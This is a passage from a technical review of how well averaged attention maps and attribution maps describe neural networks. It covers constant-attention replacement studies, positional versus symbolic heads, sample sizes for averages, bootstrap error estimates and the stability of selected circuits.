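The first step is to average the attention maps of each head $h$ over $n$ unlabelled texts: $C^h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i^h$. Because texts differ in length, their maps must be aligned. In the models studied, each input starts with a classification token and each sentence ends with a separator token. Hassid and colleagues moved the last separator to the final position of every input, and for tasks with two sentences they put the other separator in the middle. They left out the padding that fills up short inputs.

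The second step puts $C^h$ in place of the head's own map. A head multiplies its map by a set of value vectors, which carry the information from each position. Split the map for text $i$ into average and deviation as before, $A_i = C + D_i$, and write $V_i$ for the value vectors. The head's ordinary output is then

$$A_i V_i = C V_i + D_i V_i$$

and PAPA deletes the last term. The value vectors still depend on the text, so information still passes between words, but in the same proportions every time. The retained share and the entropy measure of loss describe only the deviations $D_i$, so they can't predict the damage. A head may move its attention between words that have nearly the same value vectors, and then $D_i$ is large while $D_i V_i$ is close to zero.

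In the third step, the researchers froze the original model and the altered one, then trained a separate small classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal representations. They used the difference in performance to estimate how much the model relies on adapting its attention to the input.

They also replaced only some of the heads. To choose which, they gave each head a weight $\lambda^h$ between 0 and 1 and mixed its two maps:

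$$B_i^h = \lambda^h A_i^h + (1 - \lambda^h)\, C^h$$

Every weight started at 0.5, and training adjusted the weights together with a probe. A low final weight suggests that the head can work without its own maps. The researchers then dropped the mixture, replaced the maps of the lowest-weighted heads entirely with averages, and trained a new probe.

### What the models lost

The study covered BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a base version with 144 heads and a large version with 384. All three are encoders, which read a whole text at once and don't generate text. Four of the six tasks were to classify sentences or pairs of sentences. The other two were to label each word's part of speech and to identify words that are part of a name.

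In almost every case, replacing a well-chosen half of the heads lowered the score little or not at all, and in a few cases the score went up. On the one task where the researchers compared ways of choosing heads, choosing them at random or layer by layer gave worse results than using the learned weights, and replacing the heads with the highest weights first gave the worst results.

When every head is replaced, the effect averages 8% but varies widely between tasks. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa-base with ordinary attention and with four kinds of constant map. In the "distance" map, each word attends mostly to itself and less to words further away. In the "self" map, each word attends only to itself. The "zero" map switches the heads off.

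| Task | Ordinary | Average | Distance | Self | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
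| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Hassid and colleagues say the loss never exceeds 20%. For CoLA, this is true only in absolute terms, because the score falls from 0.47 to 0.31, a drop of 16 points but a third of the original score.

The zero column puts the 8% in context. A model with its heads switched off still scores 0.87 on parts of speech, so a small percentage loss on that task is weak evidence about attention. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between "zero" and "ordinary" that the average closes. On these rounded scores, that share is 100% for parts of speech, about 90% for names, a little under 60% for CoLA and only 25% for MNLI. The labelling tasks depend largely on neighbouring words, which a constant map can supply. MNLI requires the model to compare particular words across two sentences, and the positions of those words change from input to input.

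The average was clearly the best of the constant maps that needed no labelled data. Training the maps further on labelled examples, starting from the average, raised the MNLI score from 0.69 to 0.72 and the CoLA score from 0.31 to 0.34, but barely changed the other scores. So the remaining loss probably comes from holding the map constant, and a better constant map would probably not reduce it much.

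The choice of corpus hardly mattered either. With averages computed on the MNLI texts, RoBERTa-base scored within 0.01 of its usual result on each of the other five tasks. This suggests that the averages depend mainly on the model, at least for English text in the same format. However, the test compared only scores, and different maps can lead to the same score.

The averaged maps help explain these results. Hassid and colleagues saw a diagonal in about 90% of them, meaning that each word attends mostly to itself or its neighbours. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the classification token or the separators, whose positions alignment had fixed. Averaging preserves both patterns because they fall on the same entries of the map in every text.

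Models that scored higher with ordinary attention lost a larger share of their score when it was replaced by the average. This trend is based on only six models, but it fits the idea that the stronger ones score higher because their attention adapts to the input.

The same models' performance fell further on masked-word prediction, the task of filling in a hidden word, which is also how they were pretrained. Replacing all the heads lowered the log probability they gave the correct word by 1 to 1.5 on average. If these are natural logarithms, the probability fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues suspect this happened because the models are too specialised in this task to adapt to the change, not because the task needs more attention. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task and lost only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at filling in words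 to begin with, so its score had less room to fall.

### How much depends on retraining

PAPA trains a new probe after replacing the attention, and the probe can learn to use whatever information is left. Its result therefore shows that the altered model still contains enough information for a task, but doesn't show that the original model would keep working after the replacement if nothing were retrained. Two models with equal scores may also be right on different sentences.

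Li and colleagues measured how much adaptation contributes. They trained a small generative model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. At different points during or after training, they replaced the 25% of heads whose maps varied least between texts. Replacing them between a quarter and 60% of the way through training left the final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, about 0.7% higher than with ordinary attention. Replacing them after training raised it by 8.2%. The replacement at the quarter mark immediately raised perplexity by 2.7%, so further training reversed most of that increase. In a model with a billion parameters, a replacement halfway through training left the final perplexity 0.5% higher.

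Further controls show that the low cost is only partly due to the averaged maps. In the small model, with the replacement at the halfway point, Li and colleagues compared several ways of treating a quarter of the heads:

| Treatment of 25% of the heads | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Constant average, heads with the least variation | 0.66% |
| Heads with the least variation removed altogether | 0.81% |
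| Constant average, heads chosen at random | 1.28% |

Removing the heads hurt performance only slightly more than replacing their attention with an average, so a model that continues training can largely do without them. Random constant maps of a similar form lowered performance by about 0.77%, which is also close to the result with the average. In PAPA, where the model stays frozen and every head's attention is replaced, the average performs much better than the zero map on most tasks. The averaged pattern evidently matters more when the rest of the model can't adjust to its absence.

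The harshest test in the same work used Qwen3-4B, a fully trained generative model from 2025 with 1,152 heads. Li and colleagues replaced heads with close approximations of their averages and trained nothing afterwards, not even a probe. Mean accuracy over five tasks fell by 0.4 percentage points with 10% of the heads replaced, 1.8 points with 20% and 4.8 points with 30%. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, replacing 30% reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 73.1%. When the heads were chosen by the entropy measure of loss, replacing 20% reduced accuracy by 12.1 points instead of 1.8. Hassid and colleagues' finding that half the heads can be replaced with little loss in performance therefore doesn't carry over to this model without retraining. The two studies differ in several ways, though. For example, Hassid and colleagues' method, PAPA, selected heads separately for each task,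 using that task's labels.

### Mixing without adapting

The altered models in PAPA still pass information between words. *Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) tested how much of attention's benefit comes from this mixing alone, using generative models of about 500 million parameters trained from scratch. In some, the attention maps came from a fixed set of random vectors or one fixed passage of text, so they were the same for every input. Another model processed each token separately.

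Average accuracy on seven language tasks was 40.0% without mixing, the level expected from random guessing. It was 48.0% or 50.0% with constant maps, depending on how the researchers made them, and 51.9% with ordinary attention. Constant maps therefore gave between two thirds and five sixths of ordinary attention's improvement over guessing. This agrees with Hassid and colleagues' main result and extends it to generative models that never had adaptive attention.

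At word prediction, however, the models with constant maps did much worse than the ordinary model. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage from the text before it, they were right about 1.4% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the ordinary model. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text was also about twice as high. These models had not previously been trained with adaptive attention, so the explanation that Hassid and colleagues proposed for masked words doesn't apply to them. Word prediction itself seems to need adaptive attention, although the two tasks differ, because an encoder predicting a masked word also uses the words after it.

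The loss largely disappeared when only every second layer had constant maps. Those models got 20 to 22% on LAMBADA and nearly matched the ordinary model's perplexity. When every layer except the last, or except the first and last, had random constant maps, performance on the seven tasks stayed comparable but LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero. Average accuracy over several benchmarks can therefore stay about the same even when a model completely loses an ability. The constant maps in this study were not averages of a trained model's attention, so better maps might have caused a smaller loss.

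### Position-fixed and content-dependent heads

Some heads attend to particular positions and others to particular content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by reordering the earlier words in a text. A head acts positionally if the attention at each position stays the same, and symbolically if the attention moves with the words. The paper proves that a head can do both only if it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier positions.

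Whether a head acts positionally or symbolically affects what it can compute. The proofs show that if the last token specifies a position, such as the fifth, a one-layer model can't return the symbol there using a head that acts symbolically. A simple head that acts positionally can't find the earlier occurrence of a symbol and return what is attached to it.

To score real models, the researchers wrote prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person, and swapped blocks of the prompt. In a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the early layers were mostly positional and the later ones mostly symbolic. This fits Li and colleagues' small model, where well over half of the heads with the least variation were in the first four of twelve layers. But a head's type can change with the question. The scores were mostly symbolic when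 the question was about the first block of the prompt, and became more positional as the question moved to later blocks.

If the right person's place among the 256 statements is random, averaging a symbolic head's attention maps turns their sharp peaks into a nearly flat map. When the model uses this averaged map, it mixes all the statements almost equally and loses the answer.

A positional head is safer to average but can fail too. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a small transformer on a task in which each number gives the distance to jump back in the sequence, so a "2" leads two places back. The heads that perform these jumps are positional because their target depends on distance, not on which symbol is there. But the distance depends on the number at the current position. If 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common, the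 average puts a quarter of the weight on each distance, which is wrong for every number. A constant map works only if the head's attention depends on neither the word at the current position nor the words it attends to.

That small model reached its best accuracy on the number task only after its heads became clearly positional or clearly symbolic. A letter-matching task, in which each pair of letters points to an earlier pair, needed only symbolic heads. So the heads that carry out a lookup task are the ones that an average describes worst.

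The heads that Li and colleagues could replace with little loss mostly spread their attention widely within each text. They gave 19% of it to the nearest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. Attention that is nearly even in every text varies little between texts, so an average reproduces it well. Hassid and colleagues instead saw sharp diagonals in encoders. Part of the difference comes from the selection rule, because selecting heads by variance per entry favours diffuse ones.

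Fixing such heads can even improve retrieval. Li and colleagues further trained their models on sequences with eight key-value pairs, then tested them on sequences with 64. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed recalled 54% of the values, compared with 26% for the ordinary model. Its other heads still had adaptive attention and could search. The advantage did not appear consistently when the researchers fixed heads in a model that had already learned the task.

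### Attention sinks

The first token, which drew more than half of GPT-2's attention, is an attention sink, meaning a token that gets much of a head's attention but carries little information about the text. The classification and separator tokens in Hassid and colleagues' averaged maps of encoders look like attention sinks too.

Replacing attention with its average works well for a steady sink, because the weight always falls on the same position and what the head takes from that position is almost the same for every input. *BOS Summary* (2026) confirms that the internal representation of the first token hardly varies with the input in two models that process images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It also reports that when models were changed so that the first token carried a summary of the input, the share of attention on that token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but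 by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, a text model. The first token therefore receives a large share of attention partly because it contains so little.

Sinks support the 2022 result to the extent that a head attends to one all the time. A head may instead attend to the sink by default and shift its attention when something relevant appears. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first token in 90% of texts, and in the other 10% puts it all on an earlier mention of the current word. Its average has 0.9 on the first token and the remaining 0.1 scattered over many positions. This constant map closely matches the head's attention in nine texts out of ten, but it removes the head's only contribution, which is its attention to the earlier mention in the remaining texts.

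Sinks also don't explain which heads in Li and colleagues' small model could be replaced with little loss. The selected heads gave on average only 0.02% of their attention to the first token.

### Averages over words instead of positions

PAPA averages attention by position. Attention can also be averaged by word, so that each entry is the attention that "cold", for example, typically gives to "October" wherever the two words appear. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced attention with these word-based averages in Pythia, a family of generative models with public copies from many stages of training.

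Let $W_{st}$ be the average attention that token $s$ gives to token $t$ in texts where $t$ is present. If no token is repeated, the substitute for a text $X$ is

$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}$$

where the sum runs over the tokens in $X$. This substitute depends on which words a text contains but ignores their order. The researchers also replaced each value vector with its average for that token. They did all this only where the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which covers about 65% of positions, and left the rest of the model's attention alone. The method is harsher than PAPA in some respects and milder in others, so the sizes of the losses are not comparable.

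For about the first 100 steps of training, the substitution barely affected how well the models predicted text, although their predictions were improving fast. At that stage, a head's attention to a word depended on little more than how often the word occurred. After that, the substitution made predictions worse, and the gap grew steeply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when other research finds that induction heads form. These heads predict the next token by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and using what came after it, so their attention clearly depends on the content of the input.

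Adler and colleagues compared generative models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better, but with averaged attention all three did about equally badly. The larger models' advantage therefore depended on how attention varies from input to input, which averaging removes. Hassid and colleagues saw the same tendency in their six encoders.

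Deviations from the average can also help find important heads. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by how far their output departed from what the averages predicted, and the heads that earlier studies had linked to learning from context ranked near the top. Some heads with other roles, such as tracking position, also ranked high, so a large deviation alone does not identify what a head does.

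## How many inputs does an average need before it settles?

An average describes a model's general behaviour only if a different set of inputs from the same population would give nearly the same average. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. If scores run from 0 to 1, a hundred to a few thousand inputs are usually enough to estimate the scores in a map to within 0.05. Ranking locations, or choosing the top few, can take many more inputs than estimating the scores.

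### The square-root rule

If the scores at one location have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the population and the inputs are independent random draws, the average of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, called the standard error. In about 95% of large samples, the average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the expected score. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.025, so the average is usually within 0.05 of the expected score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many inputs.

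Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, give the usual rule of thumb, which is 100 inputs for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 for 1%. These figures fit a location whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean. In general, a relative standard error of $\varepsilon$ takes

$$n = \left(\frac{\sigma/|\mu|}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

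inputs, where $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma/|\mu|$ is the coefficient of variation. A location with a coefficient of 0.5 needs only 25 inputs for a 10% error. The rare cue from earlier, which scores 1 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, has a coefficient of 7 and needs 4,900.

Signed averages can be harder to estimate. The location from earlier with scores of ±0.8 has an expected signed score of 0, so no sample size makes the relative error small. With 100 inputs, the signed average has a standard error of 0.08 and its sign is random, whereas the absolute average is 0.8 from the first input. But if the scores at a location are only normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $s$, their absolute average settles at about $0.8s$ instead of 0, and adding inputs only measures the noise more precisely.

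For a whole map, the sampling error depends on the retained share. Write $\rho$ for the retained share in the population, $A$ for the map of a random input and $\mu$ for the expected map. The expected squared norm of a single map is then $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\rho$, of which $\lVert\mu\rVert^2(1-\rho)/\rho$ is variation around the mean. Averaging $n$ independent maps divides that variation by $n$, so

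$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{A}_n - \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

This lets researchers plan a study from a small pilot. Suppose 20 maps have a retained share of 24%. Small samples inflate that figure, and the correction $(20 \times 0.24 - 1)/19$ lowers it to 20%. The relative squared error is then $4/n$, so reducing the error to 10% of the average map's norm takes 400 inputs.

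An average can need fewer inputs if they are chosen carefully rather than at random. Baniecki and colleagues use a method called kernel thinning to pick a subset that represents a dataset better than a random subset of the same size. In tests on more than 50 datasets, explanations from the chosen subset were often as accurate as those from a random subset two to three times as large. This reduces the inputs needed to estimate the average over the dataset, but if the dataset is a small sample of the population, its own sampling error remains.

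### A sample size from the range alone

The standard error requires an estimate of $\sigma$, which researchers don't have before computing some maps. Hoeffding's inequality requires only the range $R$ of possible scores (in this section $R$ no longer stands for the retained share). For independent inputs, the probability that the average misses the expected score by $t$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2nt^2/R^2)$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

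$$n = \frac{R^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

With scores from 0 to 1, a tolerated error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, one location needs 738 inputs.

A map has many locations, and each one is another chance to miss. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For a 7 by 7 map, each of the 49 cells is therefore allowed a miss probability of 0.05/49, which raises the requirement to 1,517 inputs. The requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of locations, so a 224 by 224 map, with 50,176 pixels, needs 2,903.

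These figures are safe but higher than they usually need to be. For one location with a standard deviation of 0.25, an estimate based on the standard error gives about 97 inputs, while Hoeffding's formula gives 738. The standard-error estimate rises to only 385 in the worst case, where half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

The tolerance also has to be small compared with the scores in the map. If the scores in a 7 by 7 map sum to one, as attention weights do, the average cell has a score of only 0.02, and an error of 0.05 would be more than twice that. Reducing the tolerance to 0.005 raises Hoeffding's requirement for a single cell to about 74,000 inputs. The formula is especially conservative here, because a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.02 can't have a standard deviation above 0.14. Using that value in the standard error gives an estimate of about 3,100 inputs.

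### The range for LRP and for gradients

Scaled scores have a known range, but raw attributions have no obvious limits. Binder and colleagues derive limits for LRP. One common version, the β rule, treats the positive and negative contributions to each neuron separately. It multiplies the positive shares by $1+\beta$ and the negative shares by $\beta$, then subtracts the second from the first, which keeps the total constant from layer to layer. For a network with $L$ layers, the range is at most

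$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0,\\ 2^{L-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{L-1} & \text{if } \beta > 0.\end{cases}$$

The size of the network's weights doesn't appear in this bound because each neuron passes relevance back in proportion to its inputs' contributions, and multiplying all its weights by ten leaves those proportions unchanged. The equivalent bound for a gradient map includes the product of all the layers' weight norms, which can be very large.

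For β = 0 the range is 1, and the sample sizes above apply directly. For β = 1 the bound on the range is $3 \times 4^{L-1}$, or about 790,000 for ten layers. Because Hoeffding's sample size grows with the square of the range, the result is then too large to be useful. The bounds also assume that the total relevance at the output is 1. If the starting relevance is the class score instead, the range grows in proportion to that score. Another version of LRP, the γ rule, has such a bound only when γ is large enough to limit negative contributions, a condition that Binder and colleagues did not verify in their experiments.

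They also measured convergence directly by making two separate sets of altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs, averaging the maps within each set and calculating the distance between the two averages. With 25 noisy copies per set on ResNet-50, a standard image network, the median distance for squared gradients was 447 times that for LRP with β = 0 and 69 times that for LRP with β = 1.

Most of that difference comes from the methods' units. When the researchers rescaled every average to a norm of 1, the factors fell to 2.2 and 1.0. Across the three networks they tested, the rescaled comparison favoured LRP in most cases, by a factor of up to nearly 9. In Swin, a transformer for images, averages under LRP's γ rule converged more slowly than averages of gradients. The theory explains why LRP's absolute errors are small, but a heatmap shows relative differences, and LRP's advantage in relative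 error is modest and depends on the network.

The type of gradient map also affected how quickly the average settled. For squared gradients on ResNet-50, the unscaled factor rose from 447 at 25 copies to 655 at 100, so their averages were settling more slowly than LRP's. For the gradient multiplied by the input, the factor stayed close to 337. Squaring may explain the difference, because it exaggerates the largest values, and a few extreme scores can make an average settle more slowly.

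### From copies of one image to different images

Each average in those experiments estimates the expected map for a single photograph. Hoeffding's argument also applies to averages over different images if the images are drawn independently from the population and the model, the scoring method and its settings are the same for all of them. The researcher must also choose the model, method and settings without looking at the maps being averaged.

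The range has to hold for every image in the population. The LRP bounds qualify because they apply to any input, but the largest score in a sample doesn't, since the next image may exceed it. Any rescaling should use a fixed constant or each map's own values, because dividing all the maps by the largest value in the sample makes each one depend on the others. The average converges even without alignment, but to the blurred map described earlier.

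The sample sizes carry over under these conditions, but the measured speeds don't. Photographs of different scenes usually produce more varied maps than recoloured copies of one scene, so averaging 25 to 100 photographs may leave a much larger error than averaging the same number of copies.

Independence is the easiest condition to break. Neighbouring video frames and repeated scans of one patient tend to have similar maps. If every person or recording contributes $m$ inputs and two scores from the same source have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ inputs are worth only

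$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. Take 1,000 frames from 20 game sessions, with 50 frames each and a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 64 independent frames, and no number of extra frames from the same sessions could bring the total above 67. A study of brain waves from 28 people has the same difficulty, however many recordings each person provides.

Some errors affect every map in the same way, so averaging can't reduce them. SHAP, for example, simulates the absence of a feature by filling in values from a background sample. Baniecki and colleagues point out that researchers usually draw this sample at random, and mention one method whose tests used a fixed set of 512 background points. If an unrepresentative background raises a feature's score on every input, the whole error remains in the average. By contrast, noise from the random choice of feature subsets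 shrinks in the average when it is independent from one input to the next. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) offers sampling schemes that keep this noise from changing the top features of a single explanation.

### Measuring the error with the bootstrap or split halves

A researcher can estimate the average's sampling error from the maps already computed. The bootstrap draws $n$ maps at random from the $n$ available, with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It averages them and repeats the process, often a thousand times. The standard deviation of these averages at each location estimates the standard error there. The model doesn't have to run again, because every resample reuses the same maps. When people contribute several inputs each, the bootstrap should draw people at random and include all the maps from each person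 drawn.

Bootstrapping can't detect a cue that is missing from the original sample. If a cue matters for 2% of patients, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, in which case every resample will give the cue a score of 0 with no apparent uncertainty. Each average in the multiple sclerosis study included at most 33 people, and a random sample of that size would miss such a cue about half the time. A sample needs 149 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one for whom the cue matters.

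An even simpler method is to divide the inputs at random into two equal halves, average each half, and measure the distance between the two averages. Each half's average has twice the squared error of the full average, and the two squared errors add, so the expected squared distance is four times the squared error of the full average. Half the distance between the two averages therefore estimates the error of the full average. Repeating the split several times gives a steadier estimate.

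Published tests of this kind often change the model along with the inputs. *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis* averages saliency maps from brain scans of 942 people, lists the top 20 of 400 brain regions, and checks how many of them also rank in the top 20 for subsets of about 95 or 470 people. Two unrelated lists of 20 would share one region on average. Each subset is one or more folds of a cross-validation, which normally trains a separate network for each fold, so some of the mismatch may come from retraining. But the full average includes the subset's own maps, which increases the overlap.

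*Explainable multi-task learning for multi-modality biological data analysis* avoids the first problem by training one network and keeping it fixed, so the model can't cause disagreement between folds. It computes SHAP values on each fold of the data in turn, with the remaining folds as background, and counts how often each feature reaches the top of the list. The changing background sample can still cause disagreement.

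### Settled scores with an unsettled ranking

Suppose two regions have expected scores of 0.50 and 0.48, and each has a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 inputs, both averages have a standard error of 0.025, which most readers would accept as precise. If the two regions' scores are independent, the difference between the averages has an expected value of 0.02 and a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.025^2 + 0.025^2} \approx 0.035.$$

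The expected difference is 0.57 standard errors, so the averages come out in the wrong order about 29% of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires about 850 inputs, and reducing it to 1% requires about 1,700.

Two regions' scores on the same inputs are rarely independent. If both regions score high on the same images, with a correlation of 0.8, most of the variation cancels in the difference and the order is wrong only 10% of the time. The order is wrong 32% of the time with a correlation of −0.5, where one region tends to score high when the other scores low, as can happen when the scores in a map must sum to one. A comparison should use the difference between the two scores on each input, because checking whether two separate error bars overlap ignores this correlation.

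Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, show the same problem in real data. They trained one model to predict demand for rental bikes. Without retraining it, they ranked its seven features by mean absolute SHAP value in each of 1,000 samples of 50 observations. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of samples, and another, with the month and the working-day indicator swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

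Their remedy is to report a range of ranks for each feature. They test every pair of features on the differences between their scores, correct for the number of tests, and count how many features are clearly above and clearly below each one. In one sample of 50 observations, this gave the following ranges, with 1 as the most important rank and at least 90% confidence that all the ranges are correct together:

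| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

Fifty observations are enough to settle the top two and bottom two places in the ranking, but not the middle three. At this level of confidence, either temperature or working day could be third, so a list meant to cover the top three has to include four features.

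A simpler method is to rank the features in every bootstrap sample and report the middle 90% of each feature's ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these ranges did not reliably contain the true ranks. Bootstrap samples vary around the original sample's averages, so when two nearly equal features happen to be far apart in the original sample, most resamples reproduce that gap. The pairwise method's ranges were all correct almost 100% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so they were wider than necessary.

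The pairwise method failed when scores had extremely long tails. In one simulation with 30 features, the better of two versions gave ranges that were all correct in 63% of samples of 100 observations, but in only 14% of samples of 3,000. Larger samples made the tests more decisive, but the averages were still unreliable because rare extreme values determined them. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend tests that are less sensitive to outliers in such cases. Saliency maps could well have this problem, since a few outlying pixels often dominate them.

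Maps also tend to contain many locations that hardly matter, and ranking these is pointless. In a model with 118 features, Neuhof and Benjamini found 31 with an importance of exactly zero, so the bottom 31 places could be filled in any order. Comparing only locations that clearly exceed a minimum score reduces the number of tests and makes the remaining ranking easier to read.

Researchers can also use the bootstrap to check the size and direction of each top feature's effect, since a ranking by absolute values doesn't show direction. *$\phi$-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output from those features alone. It then refits the linear model on bootstrap samples and measures how much the coefficients change. The list of top features stays fixed, so this check doesn't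 measure uncertainty about which features belong on it.

### Circuits selected from averages

Some researchers average attributions over inputs to select a circuit, the set of model components taken to produce a behaviour. If the ranking of components still changes as inputs are added, the resulting account of how the model works can change too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The components were edges, the connections that carry output from one part of a network to another.

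To score an edge exactly on one input, they ran the model normally, then ran it again with that edge carrying its value from an altered input, and recorded the change in the output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so scoring them all this way is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the change from a gradient. EAP-IG refines this by averaging gradients along a path between the original and altered inputs, as integrated gradients does.

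The exact scores had a coefficient of variation of about 0.5 across inputs, compared with above 1 for EAP's approximations. The exact calculation was practical only for GPT-2 small. The researchers ran it on two tasks, finding the indirect object of a sentence and completing a span of years with a later year. The main text mentions only the first task, but the second appears in the figures and the list of limitations.

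Méloux and colleagues describe both figures as high, but they are manageable for the average score of a single edge. By the square-root rule, a 10% standard error takes 25 inputs at a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and 100 at a coefficient of 1. Selecting a circuit is harder because it applies a cutoff to thousands of averages, and every edge close to the cutoff can move in or out of the circuit.

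The researchers compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. They repeated the whole selection on 100 bootstrap samples, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The overall means cover eight combinations of model and task for bootstrap samples and new datasets, but only five for paraphrases. For a fairer comparison, the last column below averages the published results for those five combinations.

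| Change to the inputs | Mean Jaccard index, all combinations | Mean over the same five |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the selected edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. But two bootstrap averages should differ about as much as two averages from new samples of the same size, so the gap between the first two rows is surprising. For one Llama model on the indirect-object task, circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. This large difference suggests that the two conditions differed in more than the choice of sample, so 0.561 may not reflect how much circuits would vary between fresh samples.

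Decisions about method could matter more than the inputs. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers varied two rules for the task with years. The aggregation rule combined each edge's scores over inputs by their sum, which ranks edges as a mean does, or by their median. The patching rule replaced an edge's value with one from an altered input or with an average. Changing both rules gave a circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.086 against the original. The original had 28 edges and the new circuit had 10, with only 3 shared. Most of this disagreement comes from replacing the sum with the median, because changing the patching rule alone gave a circuit of 16 edges, all of them among the original 28. On the indirect-object task, a different gradient approximation gave an index of 0.071, or one shared edge. For subject–verb agreement, a third task, the index stayed above 0.5 under all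 the alternatives.

In the task with years, the circuits with 28, 16 and 10 edges each disagreed with the full model on 19 to 20% of inputs. A good score on that test therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that would pass.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task passes, GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, with a perfect 1.00. The method usually selected a single edge in that case, so stability was easy to achieve.

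The study covers only three simple language tasks and mainly tests the EAP family of methods. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so a stable core with changing minor edges can score badly. There is some sign of such a core in GPT-2 small, where the researchers varied many settings at once and only 464 edges appeared in any of 330 circuits. The 50 most common edges each appeared in about half of the circuits or more, and the most common appeared in 92%. The instability also doesn't prove that several different circuits are equally correct, since some of it could disappear with more inputs or better approximations.

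Bootstrap samples can also help choose the edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, keep only edges whose average score has a consistent sign across resamples. But their confidence interval divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap averages by the square root of the number of resamples. That standard deviation is already the standard error, so with 100 resamples the interval is ten times too narrow, and adding resamples narrows it further without any new inputs. The filter may still remove some unreliable edges, but passing it doesn't mean an edge meets the stated 95% standard for new data.

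*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and offers a guarantee of stability. The method deletes each example with a fixed probability, selects a circuit from the rest, and repeats this many times. A component enters the final circuit if it appears in a large enough share of the runs, and is left undecided if the runs disagree. With high confidence, every decision the method makes stays the same after a limited number of insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges in GPT-2 at equal or better accuracy, and in image models they were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. By the paper's formula, a guarantee against five changes requires each run to delete at least 87% of the examples on average, so only components that show up in very small samples can qualify. A new sample would also bring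 far more than five changes, because it would replace every example.

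## Does an averaged map stay the same when the model is retrained or the data source changes?

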